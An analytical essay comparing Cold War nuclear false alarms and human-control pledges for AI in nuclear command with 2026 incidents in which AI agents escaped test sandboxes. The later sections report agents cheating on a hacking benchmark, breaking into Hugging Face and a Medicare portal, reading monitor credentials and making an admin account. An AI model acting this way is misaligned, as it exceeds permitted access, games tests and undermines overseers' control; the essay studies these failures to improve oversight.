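Scott Sagan thinks the safeguards deserve less confidence than officials gave them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he took a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed from industrial accidents and applied it to nuclear forces. Perrow argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every combination of failures. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one event quickly sets off the next, operators may not have time to work out what has gone wrong. He called the results "normal accidents" because they follow from the design and will happen sooner or later even if everyone is careful.

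Adding safety devices does not necessarily solve this problem, since each device is another part that can fail. In June 1980, for example, line checks turned into attack warnings.

Sagan also saw the false alerts as symptoms of "more serious problems" in the design of the command system, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a person who used the wrong tape, because such causes were easy to fix and did not damage the institution's reputation. This made it harder to learn from the alarms, and officials came to believe that the system was "foolproof". Forden similarly criticises repairs that solve only the last problem. The system issued false warnings from a different cause within seven months of the 1979 alarm.

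The record supports Sagan's claim that new kinds of false alarm will keep appearing. It is less clear that one of them must eventually cause a launch. A false display, misleading or missing sensor data and a bad decision by a leader would all have to occur within a few minutes, and the telephone calls between those stages give people a chance to stop the process. Officials also learned more than Sagan's argument might suggest. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and SAC later stopped its controllers from alerting the bombers on any indication of an attack. Sagan also wrote before many of the documents on these alarms were released, as the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) points out, although several of them came from his own files.

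It is hard to say what evidence would prove Sagan wrong, because a false alarm that officers catch can count either as proof that the safeguards work or as an accident that luck prevented. One fair test is whether alarms become rarer and less disruptive over time. Blair found that failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts, which supports Sagan's view of the failures and the officials' view of the response.

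Blair believed that once the war plan included launch under attack, the requirement to confirm an attack became weaker, because an order that has to go out before the missiles land cannot wait for their impact as proof. A false warning is then more dangerous, even if the sensors have improved. William Odom had raised a similar worry inside the White House in a 1979 memorandum, which the National Security Archive published.

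Defenders of the system reply that only the president can order a launch and that no false alarm has come close to producing such an order. Warrior Maven, a defence commentary site, calls the claims of near misses greatly exaggerated, citing Hart and Goldwater's finding that no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference with the president. This is a good answer to the fear that a computer or a junior officer might start a war, but it does not address Blair's worry that a president with bad information and seven minutes to act on it might give a valid order. Since no false alarm has led to such a conference, none has tested that part of the American procedure.

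US Strategic Command has procedures for avoiding warning errors and for managing those that occur, which Hayes (2026) summarises in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*. He suggests that nuclear states should share such procedures with one another as a minimum first step.

### The alarms nobody can count

If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. The known cases therefore leave out the worst possible outcome and may make the typical alarm look safer than it was.

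Secrecy also distorts the list. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012, or of Odom's early-morning call of October 1979 until 2022. Other cases may be missing because NORAD's fault records and the Soviet documents have gaps, though Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet cases are known. The accounts come largely from people with reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger. The number of cases also depends on the definition. Chatham House counted 13 near uses, but others would call several of those routine.

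Years without a launch are easier to count. Suppose the chance of a launch on a false alarm has been the same, p, every year since October 1960. The chance of no such launch in 66 years is then (1 − p)⁶⁶.

| Yearly risk of a launch on a false alarm | Chance of 66 years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 52% |
| 1 in 50 | 26% |
| 1 in 22 | 5% |

On these assumptions, a risk much above 1 in 22 a year is hard to reconcile with the absence of a mistaken launch. But a clean record is less than twice as likely at 1 in 1,000 a year as at 1 in 100, so it should hardly change the mind of someone who already favours one of those figures. The difference matters over the next 66 years, when a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would mean a 6 per cent chance of a mistaken launch and 1 in 100 would mean a 48 per cent chance.

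Counting alarms gives an even wider range. Five alarms without a launch are just about compatible with a 45 per cent chance of disaster per alarm. Treating the 3,850 missile display conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted as separate tests gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 by the same method. But officers recognised most of those signals as harmless at once, so including them makes the system look safer even though they did not test the steps that matter.

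The yearly figure also assumes that the risk stayed constant, although the sensors, war plans and politics all changed. The result is weaker still because only survivors can calculate it. If any mistaken launch would have killed everyone, anyone doing the calculation would find zero launches, however high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and some think survival is still evidence of a safer world. A mistaken launch would probably have left some people alive to record it, so the absence of launches is some evidence that the risk was low, though perhaps weaker evidence than the table implies.

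### How an alarm could have gone further

Sagan suggested that the American alarms could have been more dangerous if a Soviet missile test had taken place at the same time. That would not have been a very strange coincidence. If the chip had failed on the evening of the Soviet training launches in March 1980, SAC's display would have shown hundreds of missiles while satellites detected several real launches. Officers could still have noticed that the numbers did not match, but not that the sensors showed nothing. In a grave crisis, even that partial agreement could have made a real attack seem the more likely explanation.

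In a crisis, bombers might also already be in the air before the alarm, and Soviet leaders might already have issued the preliminary command, leaving fewer steps before a launch. Sagan thought worried officials might have sent up the bombers, or done something worse. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, considers how malfunctioning organisations could have started a war by accident during the Cuban missile crisis, when people at many levels of both militaries were making important decisions. Leaders who seem firmly in control in peacetime may have less control when thousands of officers are moving weapons.

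Chie Sunada, a disarmament campaigner, told Inter Press Service that a missile base on Okinawa received what seemed to be authenticated launch orders during that crisis. Veterans of the missile units there have disputed the story, so it is a poor basis for estimating the risk. In the same article, the scholar Sarah Bidgood warns that the next crisis could as easily unfold very differently from the earlier ones. Podvig sees some evidence for the opposite effect, that a high risk of escalation has made governments more careful during the war in Ukraine. Both effects are possible, and a cautious president could still receive a false warning from officers who had spent a week expecting an attack.

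The last possibility is that an officer simply follows the checklist. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the result would probably have been the preliminary command at worst. SAC's controller did follow his instructions in June 1980, and bomber crews started their engines. In both cases, the danger depended on what the next step allowed people to do. Orlando's argument is therefore most convincing for the final decision to launch, because no one could undo a launch ordered by mistake. It is a weaker reason to hope that junior officers will ignore their instructions, because an officer willing to dismiss a false alarm on instinct might also dismiss a real one. No one has measured how often that would happen, since none of the alarms was real.

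## AI in nuclear early warning and the pledges of human control

In each of the five alarms, people compared a warning with other evidence and decided it was false. Software could now do much of that comparison. Most nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but few of the pledges clearly cover the warning a leader would base that decision on.

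### Where AI could enter the chain

Computers have always done part of this work. In 1960, computers at Thule calculated landing points. Today's American warning systems are semi-automated, though operators still interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The newer proposals mostly involve machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers.

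Such a program could sort the sensor data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect sensor readings that suggest a malfunction.

AI could also combine reports from different sensors into one picture. By September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had announced plans to do this with satellite, radar and other intelligence. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to "make sense" of incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control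 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Using AI to brief a president or plan a nuclear response is more speculative. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that software could identify targets that matter less to the president's aims or that other weapons have already destroyed. He does not claim that anyone has built such software.

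Experts disagree about how far militaries have gone in using AI for nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, writes in its *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) that nuclear-armed states are "rapidly integrating" AI into their nuclear operations. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026), a defence commentary site, that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They say the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it still uses AI to help protect nuclear command networks from hackers. Their account fits the American programmes better, since the known work on warning consists of plans and software under development. Much less is known about Russia and China.

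AI is already common in conventional targeting. During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Officers who get used to such tools in conventional wars may expect them in a nuclear crisis too.

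### What AI could gain

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists more time for decision-makers among the possible benefits of AI in early warning. In Blair's ICBM timeline, instant analysis of the satellite data would save only about three minutes, so the president might have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. But the radars would not detect the warheads any sooner, so all the extra time would come before radar could confirm the attack.

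Reducing false alarms could matter more. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later at the White House, told ChinaTalk that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to warning and detection. The past alarms give this claim mixed support:

- In June 1980, a program that knew what normal messages looked like could have caught the stray 2s from the faulty chip. NORAD solved the problem with much simpler checks.
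- In September 1983, better software might have recognised sunlight on cloud, but only if its developers had thought to include examples of that rare alignment.
- In January 1995, comparing the research rocket with known missiles might have made the alarm more convincing, because the rocket really did resemble a Trident.

### Hardly any attacks to learn from

Warning systems have recorded many missile tests over the decades but never a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulations to train a program to recognise one. The false attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was itself a simulation, so a program trained this way might have identified it as real with great confidence.

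Developers' assumptions can also distort the data. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective information that tended to confirm their fears about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz think this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983.

Testing an AI warning program is also difficult. Of the 3,850 missile display conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted over eighteen months, officers raised four, or about one in a thousand, to a threat assessment conference. A program that wrongly raised an alarm for one harmless signal in a thousand would do no better than the officers did. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below one in 10,000, engineers would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless signals without a false alarm. At the pace of 1979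 and 1980, collecting that many would take nearly 12 years. The test would still not measure how often the program would miss a real attack.

AI errors may also be harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI tends to produce plausible but false results instead of obvious failures. The faulty chip in 1980 was easier to catch because its numbers made no sense as an attack. An enemy might also cause errors deliberately through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data from which a program learns. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists this among the risks. It also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warns that an AI-assembled picture "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders.

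Fusion could also weaken dual phenomenology. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a mistake in the program could make the two appear to agree. Officers could still catch such a mistake if they could see each sensor's data without the program's interpretation, as officers could in 1979 and 1980.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

Military crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) write that automated tracking and identification failures in the American Patriot air defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, and that the organisation habitually relied on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues write that when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had rejected the computer's correct identification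 of a civilian aircraft. Psychologists call this error algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

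People with the least background in AI changed their answers after receiving AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. Some of the advice was correct, however, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

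Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
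| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, estimated only for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when its description mentioned extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it said the adviser was still in training. The public changed their answers almost equally often in both cases.

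Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. But the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores.

The figure of 44 per cent of all trials for rejecting correct advice is doubtful. The advice was correct in about half the trials, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

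Neither experiment closely resembles missile warning. The advice was wrong about half the time, but officers would probably use a warning program only if it was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. The cadet study also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alert, which is how officers might miss a real attack.

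Software that removed most harmless signals could make this problem worse. The many such signals in 1979 and 1980 gave officers constant practice in questioning warnings. With fewer of them, officers would be less practiced when a convincing false alarm got through.

### The pledges

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that states affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire made a similar proposal at the White House that year. He recalls that Defense Department officials found it odd and wondered why anyone would do otherwise.

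Within a few years, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made some version of the promise. Most of the wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Statement | Date | What people are to control | Does it cover the warning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British defence AI strategy | June 2022 | British nuclear weapons, through "human political control" | Not explicitly |
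| US, British and French working paper | August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| Presidents Biden and Xi | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act, section 1638 | Fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | Not explicitly |
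| Chinese white paper | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible | Not explicitly |
| US report to the treaty's review conference | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference | 2026 | People's judgement is to play a "decisive role" in nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |

The word "informing" makes the American, British and French promise much broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024. Under the latter, a state could let software assess an attack without any human check, as long as a person made the final decision. Vaddi says the United States worked for a couple of years to get China to join such a statement. He calls the result a shared intent but does not call it an agreement.

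India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. Israel and North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, do not appear in the association's list.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and, by the United Nations' account, demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). But every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against the resolution, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted no, although it had already made a similar promise. It had objected to a separate resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology, according to the Arms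 Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Mennesson and Harjani still see the nuclear resolution as a useful basis for further talks. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more doubtful, citing rivalry between states and the divide between those with and without nuclear weapons.

### What a human in the loop leaves open

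The Pentagon defined "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons in general. A person is in the loop if an operator must select a particular target and authorise the attack before the weapon can attack it. A person "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but does not have to approve it. Neither definition covers what the person knows, how the information was produced or how long the person has to question it.

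In one possible failure, a program wrongly classifies a satellite warning as an attack, with high confidence. Officers who have seen the program work well for years pass the rating on. Staff contact the president and use other software to help rank the possible responses. The president then gives a valid order. A person has approved every step, but nobody has checked the data independently, and adding another person at the end would not correct the mistake.

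The president has little time to check a warning program's conclusion and hears mainly what officers choose to report. Human control therefore depends heavily on whether the warning officers can still see the original data and have the time and authority to reject that conclusion.

A president's approval could also cover more than it appears to. Vaddi imagines a future president approving one broad option and autonomous weapons then carrying out the individual strikes. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. McGuire would prohibit fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, but he thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether.

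*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an article in AI Frontiers, argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines. It identifies arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as the more realistic dangers. If this is right, the narrowest pledges prohibit something governments had little intention of doing.

### Making the pledges operational

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". As of July 2026, his association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to enforce the principle. That month, scientists, religious leaders and people from AI companies met at the Vatican and issued the Rome Declaration, which called on governments and AI developers to act. In November, the association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued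 for security agreements that would turn the principle into practical safeguards.

The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes more specific measures. Military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, and independent auditors would check their practices. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a framework for assessing the risks of putting AI into nuclear command. These measures could expose a badly tested program or the lack of a separate sensor feed. But governments keep nuclear command systems secret, and a rival could not count software from space as it counts silos. The association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis, so even a thorough assessment would have limits.

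*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for states to move away from rapid retaliation. That change would do more to protect human judgement, because officers would have hours instead of minutes to find a program's mistake. It would also reduce the military reason for using faster software. But the objections to giving up launch under attack still apply.

Reporting and audits would be easier to introduce while launch policy stays the same. Their value would depend on what auditors tested. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest one practical test. Auditors could feed the program a false attack during an exercise and see whether officers can disprove it from the original sensor data before the president's deadline.

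### The case for automated retaliation

A few strategists want more automation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need an AI-based system that could respond to an attack automatically. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond before an attack destroyed the command system. If retaliation were certain even then, an enemy would have less reason to attack.

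The command system is vulnerable, but making it more durable would address that without giving a machine the decision to retaliate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation "highly risky" and advises against it. Even the Soviet Union, which built Perimeter to address the same vulnerability, kept a person in the system.

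Automation might also make an aggressive nuclear threat more believable. A leader who threatens a nuclear attack on another nuclear power may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. If a computer will launch automatically, the leader cannot back down as easily. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

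Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three British survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version President Putin kept control, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public saw only one version, while the members of parliament (MPs) saw both.

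| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO acted | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Participants were less willing to defy the threat | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
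| Accidental use seemed more likely | Yes, by about 13 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The wording explains part of the first result. In 2023, participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this line from the later experiments because a real system might let someone override the computer.

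The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat even though they did not think it much more likely to lead to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or found it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the automated threats as more credible, which fits the public's responses better than the MPs' responses.

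The experiments give only modest evidence about a real crisis. The MPs were answering a survey with nothing at stake, and few would take part in such a decision. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove, and its opponents might suspect a hidden way to turn the system off. Explicit threats also had a drawback for the side making them, because they increased public support for military spending.

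Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and the record of false alarms is a strong reason to avoid it. The Russian system in their scenario would fire on a warning alone, without waiting for an explosion. Modern sensors may be more reliable than Cold War sensors, but a country that left such a system on through a long crisis would depend on its sensors making no serious errors in that time.

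## Human checks on fast AI incidents

Officers judged most of the nuclear false alarms within minutes, because real missiles would have left them no more time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had two weeks between the first security alert about its misbehaving AI agents and the day those agents broke into another company's servers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The agents acted very quickly, but most of the delay came from human judgement and communication.

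### The Hugging Face clock

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were looking for the test's answers. Most of the times below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and are in Coordinated Universal Time.

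| When | What happened | Who noticed or decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd activity inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows heavy agent activity that has knocked out a shared service | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuild it |
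| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July, 00.06 | Agents reach the internet again | No alert on record |
| 11 July, 04.38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents confidential data | No alert on record at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12.03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders investigate |
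| 19 July, 17.37 | The ExploitGym runs begin to shut down | Responders |
| 20 July | The two companies connect the attack with OpenAI's agents | Staff at both |

Neither company could identify the attacker on its own. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

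Outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test.

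### The Medicare clock

The second case did much less damage and took far longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. It puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Other accounts give the US date, 18 June.

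The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, they began validating OpenAI's report on 14 September and passed it the next day to the cyber centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency.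 The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI said it spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is reasonable to want validation, and Services Australia did some of its own. But OpenAI could have told the agency that it was still checking, much as NORAD stayed on the telephone with the other command posts in June 1980.

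### Where the time went

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Eight days from the first theft of data to the alert that led to a stop, after two earlier alerts | Up to 54 days |
| Attributing | Four days from Hugging Face's announcement | No separate delay, because OpenAI found the breach in its own records |
| Deciding to stop | On 27 June, staff advised against it; on 19 July, five and a half hours | Nothing left to stop |
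| Telling the victim | The day the companies made the connection | At least 29 days, then nine more to reach the prime minister's office |

In the Medicare case, noticing was the slowest stage and telling came second. The Hugging Face case is harder to classify, because OpenAI noticed something was wrong three times before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The responders of 27 June had found that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but this knowledge had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

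So the decision of 27 June probably did more harm than any lack of speed. A stop that day, followed by a proper investigation, would have come two weeks before the first theft from Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Speed mattered on 19 July. While responders investigated that afternoon, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and one agent created an administrator account for itself. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that timetable the runs would have stopped by about 13.03, before the theft of the secrets began at 14.43.

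According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped another training run on 20 September after an agent got past a network filter. By then the company was willing to stop a run over a single agent, though the halt does not show how quickly it decided.

### An attack mistaken for a test

In November 1979, NORAD officers saw a test and had to work out that it was not an attack. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders saw the early stages of a real escape and correctly connected it with a test of hacking skill. Such a test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the connection probably made the alert look less serious. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not explain why its staff thought the run could continue. Knowing that a test was in progress helped American officers dismiss false data in March 1980, but it can mislead responders when the system being tested is able to escape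 the test environment.

In 1979, some fault sent simulated missiles to NORAD's live display. NORAD's lasting remedy was to move its tests to a separate building with its own computers. AI companies need the same separation but will find it harder to achieve because agents can search for a way out, as OpenAI's did. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in July and restarted its tests, the agents regained internet access within about a day. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls.

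Better test design could also remove some of the motive. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An operator could drop such tasks, or let an agent report that it is stuck without penalty.

Isolation has limits, however. The Medicare agent needed the internet for its research, so sealing it off would have meant giving up the exercise. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR itself has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

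### Which nuclear safeguards carry over

The use of independent sensors carries over well from nuclear warning to AI, but operators should combine the sensors differently. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes sense when the next step might be a launch, but one credible alarm should be enough to pause an AI system. Suppose each of two monitors misses one real incident in ten and raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and that their errors are unrelated. If both must agree, the operator misses 19 per cent of incidents and has a false stop about once in 10,000 days. If either one is enough, the operator misses only 1 per cent but has a false stop about every 50 days.

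The monitors also have to be independent of the agents. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The Moon and the faulty chip that set off nuclear false alarms could not interfere with a second sensor. The most independent detector in July was Hugging Face, which saw the attack from outside and used equipment that OpenAI did not run. A developer can therefore gain another sensor at little expense by making it easy for outsiders to report strange activity.

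Graded conferences kept thousands of harmless signals away from the American president. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a comparable scheme for AI, with five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would probably have been level 1 on its own. Together with the observations from May and the alert of 5 July, it might have reached level 2.

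Such a scale rates a test environment as the mildest setting, which is a weakness because the Hugging Face attack began in one. Grades are useful for deciding whom to wake, but requiring a high grade before staff can stop anything would repeat the mistake made in June.

The third safeguard is to take reversible steps early. SAC's crews started their engines on doubtful warnings because they could shut them down again. Operators can likewise pause a run, cut its network access or cancel its passwords. Early steps help an AI operator more than they helped SAC, because pausing an agent may end the incident, while starting a bomber's engines doesn't stop an incoming missile. OpenAI took such steps on 5 July, but two days later it undid the most important one by resuming its tests. Resuming them may have been its weakest decision, though it gets less attention than the failure to stop.

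Separating warning from response needs the most adaptation for AI companies. Hart and Goldwater wanted NORAD to judge whether an attack was real without also having to think about saving bombers. At an AI company, the pressure is to keep going, because stopping delays research and perhaps a product. The people who judge an alarm should therefore be able to pause a run without asking its owner, and someone other than the owner should approve restarting it. OpenAI says it is clarifying who may pause, isolate and restore a system, but those people would all work for OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigators were outsiders, but they arrived after the incident.

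### A stop can be undone

The largest difference between the two problems is that nobody can recall a missile launched on a false alarm, while an operator who pauses an AI system by mistake can usually restart it after losing some hours of work. With AI, the irreversible mistake is stopping too late, because restarting the system doesn't bring back stolen data or repair a damaged hospital network.

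Nuclear procedure rightly requires strong evidence before a launch, whereas an AI operator should require strong evidence before letting a suspicious system continue. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff must pause unless they can show that the alarm is false. The company is also building equipment to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not answer. In the Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, silence from the leadership was one of the conditions for launching.

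The July timings support making some stops automatic from the start. Hugging Face's server first leaked on 11 July, and its credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. A person given 30 minutes to consider the alarm would have been too late to prevent that. The agents needed another 11 hours before they could run commands on a Hugging Face server, and then just under 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers, so a check within an hour would still have prevented most of the damage.

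An automatic stop pauses the system without waiting for a person, who then decides whether to restart it. This is a better use of human judgement, because the person can take a day to look at the evidence while the system is paused. The protection still depends on the quality of the review. Before approving a restart, someone should be able to explain how the agents got out and show that the repair holds against agents trying to defeat it. OpenAI's staff had blocked the known routes by 6 July, but the agents found others.

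OpenAI claims that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but engineers who already know what an incident looked like can easily find a monitor that would have caught it. A page alone would not have been enough, since the alert of 27 June also reached people who could have stopped the run.

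### What false stops and late stops cost

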